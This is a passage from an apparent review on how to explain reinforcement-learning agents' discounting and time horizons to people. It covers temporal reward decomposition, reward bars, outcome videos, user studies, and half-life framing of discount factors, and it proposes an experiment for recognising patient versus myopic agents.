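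Such numbers show which action the agent prefers, but not when it expects to be rewarded. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 13.7 in three steps is worth almost the same as a reward of 10 now (13.7 × 0.729 ≈ 9.99). Temporal reward decomposition and temporal policy decomposition aim to recover this timing.

### Predicting each reward separately

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. If it flies down, it collects four coins worth 1 point each, one after another. If it flies up, it gets nothing until it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points. The Q-values, 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, don't show this difference in the size and timing of the rewards.

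Temporal reward decomposition replaces each Q-value with a list. The list has one number for each of the next N steps and a final number for everything later, all already discounted. With N = 4, the drone's lists are:

- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Each list adds up to the usual Q-value, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Nobody can work backwards from 3.26 to the list, however, so the agent has to learn the list itself. The method takes an agent that estimates Q-values with a neural network, widens the network's output to N + 1 numbers per action, and trains it further. After each step, the program does the following:

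1. It adds up the list for every action available in the new situation, and selects the action with the highest total.
2. It multiplies that action's list by γ and moves each number one place later, since a reward two steps from the new situation is three steps from the old one.
3. It puts the reward it has just received at the front, and merges the last two numbers so that the list keeps its length.
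4. It adjusts the network to bring its prediction for the old situation closer to this list, number by number.

For example, the correct list after the drone's first move down is 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0. Multiplying each number by 0.95, shifting the numbers one place and putting the 0 points from the first move at the front gives the "down" list above. Towers and colleagues also trained the network on the total alone, but it did not learn the right lists, probably because many different lists have the same total.

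The researchers retrained existing agents for three Atari video games, using the old agents as teachers. Each run took 5 million steps, or about seven hours on one graphics processor. Training was about 10% slower than usual, partly because of the teacher. The new agents played about as well as the old ones, and lists of up to 40 steps did not visibly harm performance.

The result is a chart of the rewards the agent expects. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens, the chart has a peak every eight or nine steps. The first two peaks are sharp, and later ones spread over several steps because the agent is less sure when those rewards will come. Comparing the charts for two actions can also show how the choice between them affects expected rewards. In Seaquest, a submarine game, firing brings a reward slightly earlier than waiting does, and the two charts are the same after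 that, so the choice affects only when the agent gets that reward.

These numbers are more closely tied to behaviour than a language model's stated reasons, because the agent adds them up to choose its action. But they have several limits as evidence of a time horizon:

- The published Atari charts leave out the discounting, so they show when the agent expects rewards but not how much it values them. A viewer who saw both versions could work out γ. The drone's chest is worth 4 points on arrival and 3.26 at the start, for instance, and 3.26 ÷ 4 is 0.95⁴.
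- A chart may be too short. The Atari agents had γ = 0.99, at which the first 40 steps carry only 33% of the total weight. The other 67% goes into the final number, without any timing. Each number can cover several steps instead, but then the viewer no longer knows in which of them the reward should arrive.
- Averages hide some differences. An expected reward of 0.1 at each of ten steps could mean one reward at an uncertain time, or ten separate small chances.
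- The designer chooses N, so the length of the chart is not the agent's planning depth. These agents look up learned estimates and do not simulate the next 40 steps.

### Predicting what will happen at each step

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) train a separate predictor without changing the agent. The user chooses an outcome, such as a reward or an event, and the predictor estimates its average value at each future step if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. For an event, this average is the probability that the event happens at that step.

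The predictor first learns running totals, which are the outcomes expected over the next one step, two steps and so on, up to a limit H. The five-step total is the outcome of the first step plus the four-step total from the situation that follows, so each total builds on a shorter one. Subtracting the four-step total from the five-step total then leaves the outcome expected at the fifth step. (If the totals include discounting, the predictor also has to divide it out.)

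Running totals can use exploratory data, which includes actions the agent would not normally choose, so the predictor can also show what would follow from an action the agent rejected. Recording the agent's behaviour and averaging the results would be simpler, but it would cover only the actions the agent takes.

In one test, a simulated taxi had to collect a passenger and reach a destination without running out of fuel. Each move used one unit of fuel, and traffic held the taxi up 10% of the time. With 10 units of fuel, the chart showed a likely pick-up at steps 4–5 and a drop-off at steps 9–10. With 9 units, it showed refuelling first, a pick-up from step 18 and a drop-off from step 23. Someone who saw only the taxi's first few moves towards the petrol station might not have realised that it was going there so that it could drop off a passenger more than 20 steps later.

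The taxi trained for 500,000 steps and each predictor for 5 million. Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predicted probabilities against exact calculations. The root-mean-square error was below 0.025 for every event, but the largest errors were 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and 0.78 for actions it didn't. They conclude that the explanations are trustworthy, which is true on average, but a user who asks about an action the taxi didn't choose could occasionally get a very misleading answer.

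The errors were mostly underestimates, because every prediction starts at zero and the longer totals depend on the shorter ones. A chart from a poorly trained predictor could therefore leave out late events and make a far-sighted agent look short-sighted.

The chart also omits everything after step H. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the omitted value is at most γ^H/(1−γ). With H = 30, that is up to 4% of the largest possible value for γ = 0.9, but up to 74% for γ = 0.99. The omission hardly mattered for the taxi because its trips usually ended within 30 steps. A task with no end would need a much longer chart.

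The predictor shows what the policy leads to, not what the agent values, which is a more basic problem for anyone studying patience. The myopic copy of a far-sighted agent, described earlier, would have the same chart of future events. Temporal reward decomposition would distinguish the two if the chart included discounting, because the copy's numbers would all be zero after the first. But training the lists requires knowing γ, so people can use the method to communicate an agent's patience to others but not to discover it.

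### Reward bars and outcome videos

Reward bars split an agent's value by kind of reward instead of by time. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies, and a chart shows each Q-value as a bar. Each bar is a discounted total over the whole future, so a small loss soon and a large loss later can produce bars of the same height.

Counterfactual videos show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, made such videos for a simulated car on a motorway. Their program forces the car to take its second-best action once, then lets it follow its policy for seven more steps. The video shows this alternative as a red rectangle moving away from the original car. Viewers can see when events happen, but only within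 those few steps. The car may also undo the forced action straight away, which leaves little to see.

The drone example shows how the displays differ:

| Display | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 3.26 | 3.52 |
| Reward bars | treasure 3.26, coins 0 | treasure 0, coins 3.52 |
| Temporal reward decomposition | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 | 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 |
| Temporal policy decomposition | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
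| Outcome video | a long flight to the chest | one coin after another |

A video that stopped after three steps would leave out the chest altogether, and the drone would seem to be flying up for nothing.

### What people learn from bars and videos

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course. They watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, in which a tank had to attack one of the objects around it. Before each decision, they predicted the target. Afterwards, one group saw reward bars, a second saw saliency maps (images that highlight the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's estimates), a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions.

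The researchers scored these descriptions against four basic facts about the agent, such as that it tried to maximise its score. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Reward bars probably contributed, because the two groups that saw them scored higher, combined, than the two that didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison gave weaker evidence for saliency maps (p = 0.086).

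Thirteen people wrote that the agent considered future situations when choosing its current action, which is close to judging it far-sighted. Nine of them had seen reward bars. About half of all participants had seen the bars, so even if the bars made no difference, nine or more of the thirteen would have seen them about 13% of the time. The agent's γ was 0.9 throughout, so the study can't show whether people would have described a more myopic agent differently.

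Another 15 people noticed that the tank behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed, which would end the round. Ten of them had seen saliency maps, which could show that the agent was responding to its own health. This suggests that an explanation can help people notice how the approaching end of a round affects an agent's behaviour, even if the explanation contains no information about time.

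The bars also showed that the agent expected heavy losses from damaging its own side, although it almost never attacked an ally. It had learned these estimates while it was still making random moves, which sometimes hit allies, and it kept them after the random moves stopped. Eight people noticed that the agent overestimated these losses, and all of them had seen the bars. A chart of rewards over time could contain the same sort of error, since it would also show the rewards the agent had learned to expect rather than those it would receive.

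People who described the agent better did not reliably predict its actions better. At three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars made the least accurate predictions, and the control group made the most accurate. Some people in the group with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, when a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy" would have worked. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, also found that people who saw reward bars considered the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps.

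Reward bars are most useful for working out an agent's preferences. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 127 of the 164 people recruited for a study with a driving game, and 159 of another 164 recruited for one with Pac-Man. Participants had to identify which rewards each agent prioritised, and those who saw reward bars did significantly better in both games. The researchers acknowledge that the task may have favoured the bars, which come close to displaying the answer.

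Amitai and colleagues used a similar task to compare reward bars with their outcome videos. They recruited 147 people for the first study and analysed data from 115, each of whom saw one type of explanation. For the second, they recruited 50 people and analysed data from 49, each of whom saw every type except the ordinary video.

| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
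|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video of the agent | 31% | not tested |
| Outcome video | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Outcome video and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Videos and bars together were significantly better than either alone, and the difference between videos and bars was not significant. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study did not have this problem and gave almost the same result. The two explanations seem to complement each other, because the bars show what the car is trying to achieve and the video shows what it does to achieve it. People given both still got more than a third of the answers wrong.

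### Whether people can read a chart of future rewards

Neither of the papers that introduced the two decompositions tested them on users. Towers and colleagues later did so for temporal reward decomposition, in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from a picture of the game and an explanation. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, and guessing among the four goals would give 25% correct.

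People were right 34.9% of the time when they saw a chart and a written summary of the agent's next 40 expected rewards, and 53.0% of the time when they saw a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. With a description of the agent's next action or a saliency map, their accuracy was close to guessing.

The chart's modest success came mostly from one goal. People recognised the agent in 50.5% of cases when it was trying to lose a life, but averaged only about 30% for the other three goals. The researchers point out that the agent trying to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs alone.

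The timing should have helped with the other goals. The surviving agent received half a point at every step, which would make an almost flat chart, whereas the dot-eater received a whole point whenever it ate a dot. Most people apparently could not use this difference. This is the most direct evidence on whether non-specialists can read such charts, and it is discouraging. But some participants said they found the explanations or the task confusing, and participants had only four questions to get used to each display. Clearer instructions and some practice might improve the results.

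### Confidence and satisfaction

How people feel about an explanation is a poor guide to how much they learn from it. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Correct | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Chart and summary of future rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
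| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People found the description of the next action almost as clear as the video, though their answers with it were barely better than guessing. They gave the reward chart the lowest ratings, even though it was the second most useful explanation. Their confidence in single answers was also a weak guide to accuracy. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the description of the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time. With the video, however, more confident answers tended to be more accurate.

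Amitai and colleagues found large differences in accuracy but no significant differences in confidence or satisfaction. In the first study, participants who saw the ordinary video gave 31% correct answers but reported the highest average satisfaction. In the second, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination of bars and video last, and one of them called it too confusing. Septon and colleagues also found that reward bars improved people's answers but didn't make people more confident or satisfied than a well-chosen video did.

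*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) shows how a game image would have to change for the agent to act differently. These explanations helped people understand agents' strategies but left them dissatisfied. The researchers suspect this was partly because the generated images were of poor quality.

Accuracy and satisfaction can also rise together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. Those who saw images of what the robot had expected its surroundings to look like found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. The people who saw the images were also more satisfied, trusted the robot more and found the task less demanding. The images may have been easier to use because people could compare them with the real scene, whereas they would have to interpret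 a reward chart first.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, for example by having them predict an agent's next action or identify its goal. People's opinions of an explanation can't replace a test of understanding, but they are still worth collecting because people may not use an explanation they dislike.

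### A test for recognising patience

None of these studies asked people to tell a myopic agent from a far-sighted one. Anderson and colleagues used a single agent, and Singh and colleagues changed the robot's surroundings. In the studies by Septon, Amitai, Towers and their colleagues, the agents differed in what they were rewarded for, as they did in the user study in *RACCER* (2023), which compares two ways of generating counterfactual explanations. People may therefore be able to learn an agent's goals from an explanation but not how much it values later rewards.

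A direct test would need agents with the same reward function and different values of γ. They should also perform about equally well, or people could label the weaker agent myopic. Lamont and colleagues gave their agent a suitable choice, between 4 points at every step and a prize after six steps, but their prize of 1,000 made the reward for waiting far too large. If the prize were 25, given on the sixth step, an agent with γ = 0.99 would still wait and one with γ = 0.5 would still take the 4 points. Over 198 steps, they would earn 825 and 792 points, a difference of only 4%.

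Participants should see the agents in a situation where both take the same next action, so that the action doesn't give the answer away. If both agents start one step from the prize, for example, both will collect it. The impatient agent will then go back to taking 4 points, while the patient one will start waiting for the next prize. Their charts for the next seven steps would look like this:

| Chart | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
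|---|---|---|
| Expected rewards | 25, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 25 |
| Expected rewards after discounting | 25, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 | 25, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 23.5 |

The researchers would randomly assign people to see no explanation, reward bars, an outcome video, or one of these two charts. Reward bars with one bar for small rewards and one for prizes would be a useful comparison because they show which rewards the agent is seeking but not when it expects to get them. The researchers would have to scale each agent's bars to the same total height, since the agents' Q-values here are 29 and 427 and people might otherwise just pick the agent with the taller bars. The charts should not state γ, because how well people understand a stated discount factor is a separate question.

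Each participant would judge which of two agents cares more about later rewards. They would then predict what each agent would do if the prize were three or twelve steps away, with its size adjusted so that the two agents should choose differently. The prediction matters because someone could learn to match a chart with the word "patient" without understanding what follows from it. Participants would rate their confidence after every answer and their satisfaction at the end, and the researchers would analyse these ratings separately from accuracy.

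If people guess correctly half the time without an explanation and 65% of the time with one, researchers who collect one answer per person would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person more questions would reduce this number, but less than proportionally, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

If the discounted chart worked better than the undiscounted one, people would be using the shrinking value of later rewards, not just their timing. If the video was the only explanation that worked, designers would do better to show people what a patient agent does than to show its estimates.

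A harder version would add an agent with γ = 0.99 that knows its run will end in five steps. This agent would also collect the prize and then take 4 points at a time, because the next prize would come too late. Its undiscounted chart would match the impatient agent's until the deadline and then drop to zero. People who understand the chart should say that this agent is patient but short of time, and predict that it would wait for the next prize if the run were longer.

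## Putting discounting into plain words and numbers

If a program has a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and acts ten times a second, a reward one minute away counts for almost nothing. A non-specialist who hears only the discount factor may think the program hardly discounts at all, because 0.99 is so close to 1. The designer can avoid this misunderstanding by saying how long a reward takes to lose half its value.

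### From a discount factor to a half-life

The half-life is the number of steps, n, after which a reward counts for half its full value, so that γⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives n × ln γ = ln 0.5, so

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln γ

Multiplying by the length of a step converts the answer to time:

| γ | Half-life in steps | Ten steps a second | One step a minute | One step a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
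| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.7 seconds | 6.6 minutes | 6.6 days |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7 seconds | 69 minutes | 69 days |
| 0.999 | 693 | 69 seconds | 11.5 hours | 1.9 years |

Half-lives also make it easier to compare agents. Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than one step to the half-life, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds more than 600.

A designer can also start from a half-life of h steps and calculate γ = 0.5^(1/h). For an agent that acts once a minute, a half-life of one day requires a γ of about 0.9995. If the designer later makes the agent act every 30 seconds but keeps the same γ, the half-life falls to 12 hours.

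### Errors about repeated percentages

When γ = 0.99, we can also say that a reward loses 1% of its remaining value with each step of delay, but people easily misread this. If they subtract 1% of the original value each time, they will conclude that a reward 100 steps away is worthless, when it still keeps about 37% of its value. This misreading makes a reward's value reach zero exactly at the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so telling people that an agent has an "effective horizon of 100 steps" could make them think it has a deadline.

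Many people ignore compounding. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurately comparing the values of financial assets. About a third of them treated compound interest as simple interest, even though they could use a calculator. People also underestimated an asset that was losing value, the case most like discounting. A simple graphical aid did not help.

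In Levy and Tasoff's model, people who ignore compounding make larger errors when the periods are shorter. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value a day, or about 26% a month. After 90 days it keeps 40% of its value, but someone who ignores compounding would calculate 10% from the daily rate and 22% from the monthly one. The model assumes that people don't make this mistake about their own patience, because they can feel how much they want a later reward without calculating it, but someone who reads about another agent's discount factor has to do the calculation.

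*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) provides the closest evidence that half-lives would help. Schonger and Sele told 459 Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of a disease. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Either way, there would be about a million cases after 30 days.

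| Question | Told the daily growth rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases after 30 days? | 90% underestimated growth; median answer 15,000 | 67% underestimated growth; median answer 256,000 |
| How long until there are a million cases? | 42% underestimated growth; median answer 30 days | 21% underestimated growth; median answer 30 days |

Giving people doubling times helped, and so did asking them for a length of time. Both also helped when students judged how much the country would gain by slowing the disease, which is similar to comparing two agents with different discount factors. This suggests telling people when a reward will have lost half its value instead of giving them a percentage.

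The benefit may be smaller for discounting, because discounted values shrink with delay. In Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made considerably smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones.

People can misunderstand half-lives too. *Half-life and Lifeworld* (Hull, Budimaier and Krebs, 2024) reviews research on how people think about radioactive decay. Newspaper articles after the Chernobyl accident often implied that a radioactive substance stays dangerous for a fixed time and then becomes safe. Someone who thinks of discounting this way will believe that a reward keeps its full value for 69 days and then counts for nothing. Giving several points on the curve is therefore safer, such as half the value after 69 days, a quarter after 138 and an eighth after 207.

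### Half-value delays for hyperbolic discounting

For a hyperbolic discounter, the half-value delay is 1/k, or 100 days at k = 0.01 per day.

Psychologists can measure this delay directly. In *Examining relationships between delay and probability discounting and perceived stress*, people chose between getting half of a sum immediately and all of it later. The delay increased each time they chose to wait and decreased each time they didn't, until it was close to the delay that would make the two options equally attractive to them.

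Calling 1/k a hyperbolic discounter's half-life is misleading because each further halving takes longer. At k = 0.01, a reward counts for half after 100 days, but for a quarter only after 300 and an eighth after 700. An exponential discounter with a half-life of 100 days would reach those last two points after 200 and 300 days. An explanation of hyperbolic discounting should therefore state how much a reward counts after at least two different delays.

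*When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) suggests using γ = 1/(1 + k) when a single γ has to stand in for a hyperbolic discounter. The paper considers an app that decides when to encourage someone to do something worthwhile, such as physiotherapy exercises. It proves that, under simplifying assumptions, an app using this γ will never miss an occasion when the person needs encouragement. In simulations where the app had to learn how the person's situation worked, it also did better with this γ than with an approximation of the person's true hyperbolic curve.

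The substitute is a cautious choice because it underestimates people's patience. For k = 0.01, it gives a half-life of about 70 days, whereas the true half-value delay is 100 days. The underestimate is useful if unnecessary reminders do less harm than missed ones, but it would mislead anyone trying to measure a person's patience. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute also leaves out the change of mind that distinguishes hyperbolic discounters.

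### Four ways to describe patience

Consider an exponential agent with a half-life of one week. There are at least four ways to describe its patience:

| Form | Example | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | "A reward counts half as much for every week of delay." | How fast value falls at any delay | Which rewards the agent can get |
| Exchange rate | "10 points now equal 20 in a week." | The point at which the agent would switch | What happens at other delays |
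| Timeline | "It expects 5 points tomorrow and 20 on day ten." | When the agent expects rewards | How much it values them now |
| Paired example | "It would give up 10 points now for 25 in a week, but not for 15." | What the agent would do | The exact switching point |

A single exchange rate between points now and points later doesn't determine the shape of the discount curve. If 10 points now are worth the same as 20 points in a week, they are worth the same as 40 points in two weeks to an exponential agent, but only 30 to a hyperbolic one. Readers who add another 10 points for the second week will get the hyperbolic answer. Giving the rates for both one week and two weeks removes the ambiguity.

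Exchange rates are also less reliable for people than for programs with a fixed γ. People's patience depends on the amount, so an exchange rate that is right for $30 may be wrong for $80. Keidel, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Association of temporal discounting with transdiagnostic symptom dimensions*, asked 731 Americans to choose between hypothetical payments. The participants' average discount rates imply a half-value delay of about 74 days when the later payment was $25–35, 51 days when it was $50–60, and 198 days when it was $75–85.

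The wording of the premium also matters. In *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task*, emphasising the relative difference between two payments changed people's discount rates and made them depend less on the amount. So "twice as much in a week" may leave a different impression from "10 points more in a week", even when the first payment is 10 points and the two offers are the same.

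A timeline, such as the charts from temporal reward decomposition, shows patience only if it has a second row with the discounted values. A paired example needs no calculation from the reader but is less exact. The example in the table shows only that the half-life is between about 5 and 12 days.

No experiment described here compares how well people understand an agent when given each of these four forms. For most readers, a half-life followed by a paired example is a reasonable choice, because the half-life covers every delay and the example shows what it means for a decision.

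### How the wording of a delay changes people's choices

Most research on how to describe delays tests what people choose for themselves, not what they understand about another agent. An explainer can learn from these findings that two equivalent descriptions may feel different, but not which one gives readers a more accurate picture.

The best-supported finding is that people are more patient when they see a date instead of a number of days. Keidel and colleagues offered the same payments both ways, for example $25 "in 19 days" or "on November 30". The average discount rate implied that a payment lost half its value after about 118 days when the delay was given as a number of days, and after about 181 days when it was given as a date. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes several experiments that found the same effect and one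 that didn't. That one mixed dates and durations at random, whereas the others kept them apart.

One possible reason is that a date seems closer or discourages people from calculating. Keidel, Schröder and colleagues (2024), in *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 31 students as they made such choices. When the choices gave dates, the students looked longer at when the payments would arrive, and brain areas that earlier studies had linked to imagining events were more active. The effect was weaker in students with more activity in frontal areas, perhaps because they were converting the dates into days.

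If dates make a wait seem shorter to readers too, an agent that refuses to wait "until 30 November" could seem less patient than one that refuses to wait "19 days". An explainer comparing two agents should therefore describe both delays in the same way.

Describing a delay in parts has had inconsistent effects on patience. Yang and colleagues offered students 1,000 yuan "after 6 months", or after passing through the first month, the second month and so on up to the sixth. With the second wording, the students felt the wait was longer (52.5 on a 100-point scale, against 47.8) but valued the delayed money more highly, at 695 yuan instead of 648. An earlier study had found that such wording made people less patient. Yang's students all saw the short version first, so the order may have affected the results.

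People also become more patient when an offer spells out that taking money now means receiving nothing later. They are more likely to wait for $150 in a year if the alternative is "$100 today and $0 in one year" instead of just "$100 today". According to *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, the later zero causes this effect, and adding "$0 today" to the delayed option makes no difference. It makes sense to state what each option brings at both times when explaining an agent, so that readers don't overlook what the agent gives up.

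### Saying why an agent takes the sooner reward

Describing an agent as "short-term" doesn't explain why it took a smaller, sooner reward. A more useful description gives the reason and says what would change the choice:

| Reason | Plain statement | What could change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Steep exponential discounting | "It counts rewards half as much for every hour of delay." | A large enough later reward |
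| Hyperbolic discounting | "It plans to wait, but takes the smaller reward once that is close." | A commitment made in advance |
| Shallow planning | "It works out only its next five moves." | Bringing the later reward within five moves |
| Deadline | "Nothing after 6 p.m. counts." | A later deadline |

The statement about hyperbolic discounting describes a naive agent. A sophisticated agent may avoid temptation or commit itself early, and an explanation of its behaviour should include this. "It cares less about the future" is wrong for an agent that only plans five moves ahead, or one that gives full weight to every reward before its deadline.

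If several reasons apply at once, the explanation should give each one separately. If the explainer has seen only the choice, it is more accurate to say "It took the sooner reward, and we don't know why".

### Teaching people to look further ahead

Explaining a far-sighted strategy in words may not be enough for people to use it. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, taught far-sighted planning with an automatic tutor. Participants moved a spider through a web in three steps, collecting or losing money at each. They could gain at most $4 on the first step, $8 on the second and $48 on the third. The amounts were hidden, but participants could reveal any of them for $1 each before moving.

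The best strategy is to check the possible end points first and go straight to the $48 once you find it. The researchers calculated the value of every possible click in advance. If a participant made a poor click, the tutor made them wait briefly and highlighted a better one. This gave the first group feedback on how they planned, while a second group received feedback only on their moves and a third received none.

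All groups then solved new problems without help. On a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 100 is the best possible performance, they scored:

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same three-step task | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Harder five-step task | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step task a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

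Each row comes from a separate experiment. In the first, participants who had received feedback on planning began by checking an end point in 97.7% of the test problems, compared with about 65% for the others. The benefit was much smaller in the road trip, where hotel prices varied most at the final stop, and feedback on planning was not reliably better than feedback on moves. In another experiment, people kept using the strategy where it had no particular advantage, so they had learned the habit but not when it was useful.

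In an earlier report on the tutor, *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues compared practice with verbal instruction. They told everyone the strategy in words and tested them a day later on the five-step task. People who only read about the strategy earned $24.20 per problem, while those who also practised with the tutor earned $38.00. People who watched a video of the strategy earned $38.80, so a demonstration worked as well as practice.

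Despite the title, these experiments provide little evidence about patience. Every dollar counted equally towards the total, and the last step came soon after the first. Someone who checked only the first step was planning too shallowly, whatever value she put on later rewards. Participants also didn't have to explain or predict another agent's behaviour. Still, the results suggest that a written explanation of an agent should include worked examples and give readers some practice.

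### A sample explanation and how to check it

Here is such an explanation for an imaginary delivery robot that chooses an action once a minute with γ = 0.99:

> This robot delivers parcels from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. It earns 10 points for a small parcel and 30 for a large one. It tries to earn as many points as it can, but later points count for less. The value of a point halves with every 69 minutes of delay, so a large delivery counts as 30 points if the robot can make it now, 15 if it takes 69 minutes, and 7.5 if it takes 2 hours and 18 minutes. Delay alone never reduces the value to zero. If the robot can make only one of two deliveries, it will give up a small one now for a large one in 90 minutes, but not for a large one in two hours. It works out the results of its choices up to four hours ahead and ignores anything later. Deliveries after 6 p.m. earn nothing.

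Asking readers whether this is clear would be a poor test. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that people greatly overestimate how accurately they judge exponential growth. Knowing that people commonly underestimate such growth doesn't prevent the error. In Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), a further analysis of the disease experiment, 83% of the students who saw daily growth rates thought that most others would underestimate the number of cases, yet 90% did so themselves.

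Readers may understand what a half-life is without applying the idea, so asking them to define it is not enough. Hull and colleagues taught 21 students in their last year of school about half-lives and then had them write about storing radioactive waste. None of the students mentioned half-lives, even those who had understood the idea.

Better questions ask what the robot will do in new situations. In each choice below, it can make only one of the two deliveries:

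| Question | Answer | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a large delivery count if it takes 3 hours and 27 minutes? | 3.75 points | Treating the half-life as an expiry date |
| At 10 a.m., will the robot choose a small delivery now or a large one at 11:15? | The large one, which counts as about 14 points | Thinking that the robot considers only immediate rewards |
| At 10 a.m., it plans to skip a small delivery at noon for a large one at 1:30 p.m. Will it change its mind at noon? | No | Assuming hyperbolic discounting |
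| At 10 a.m., will it give up a small delivery now for a special one worth 500 points at 3 p.m.? | No, because it looks only four hours ahead | Confusing planning depth with discounting |
| At 5 p.m., will it choose a small delivery now or a large one at 6:15? | The small one, because 6:15 is too late | Overlooking the deadline |

The special delivery would count as about 25 points if the robot looked far enough ahead, so discounting alone can't explain why it takes the small one.

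Readers can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Someone who thinks the robot is impatient will correctly predict that it makes the small delivery at 5 p.m. Asking what the robot would do if it worked until 8 p.m. can reveal the mistake. It would then choose the large delivery at 6:15, but this reader will probably expect it to make the small one again.
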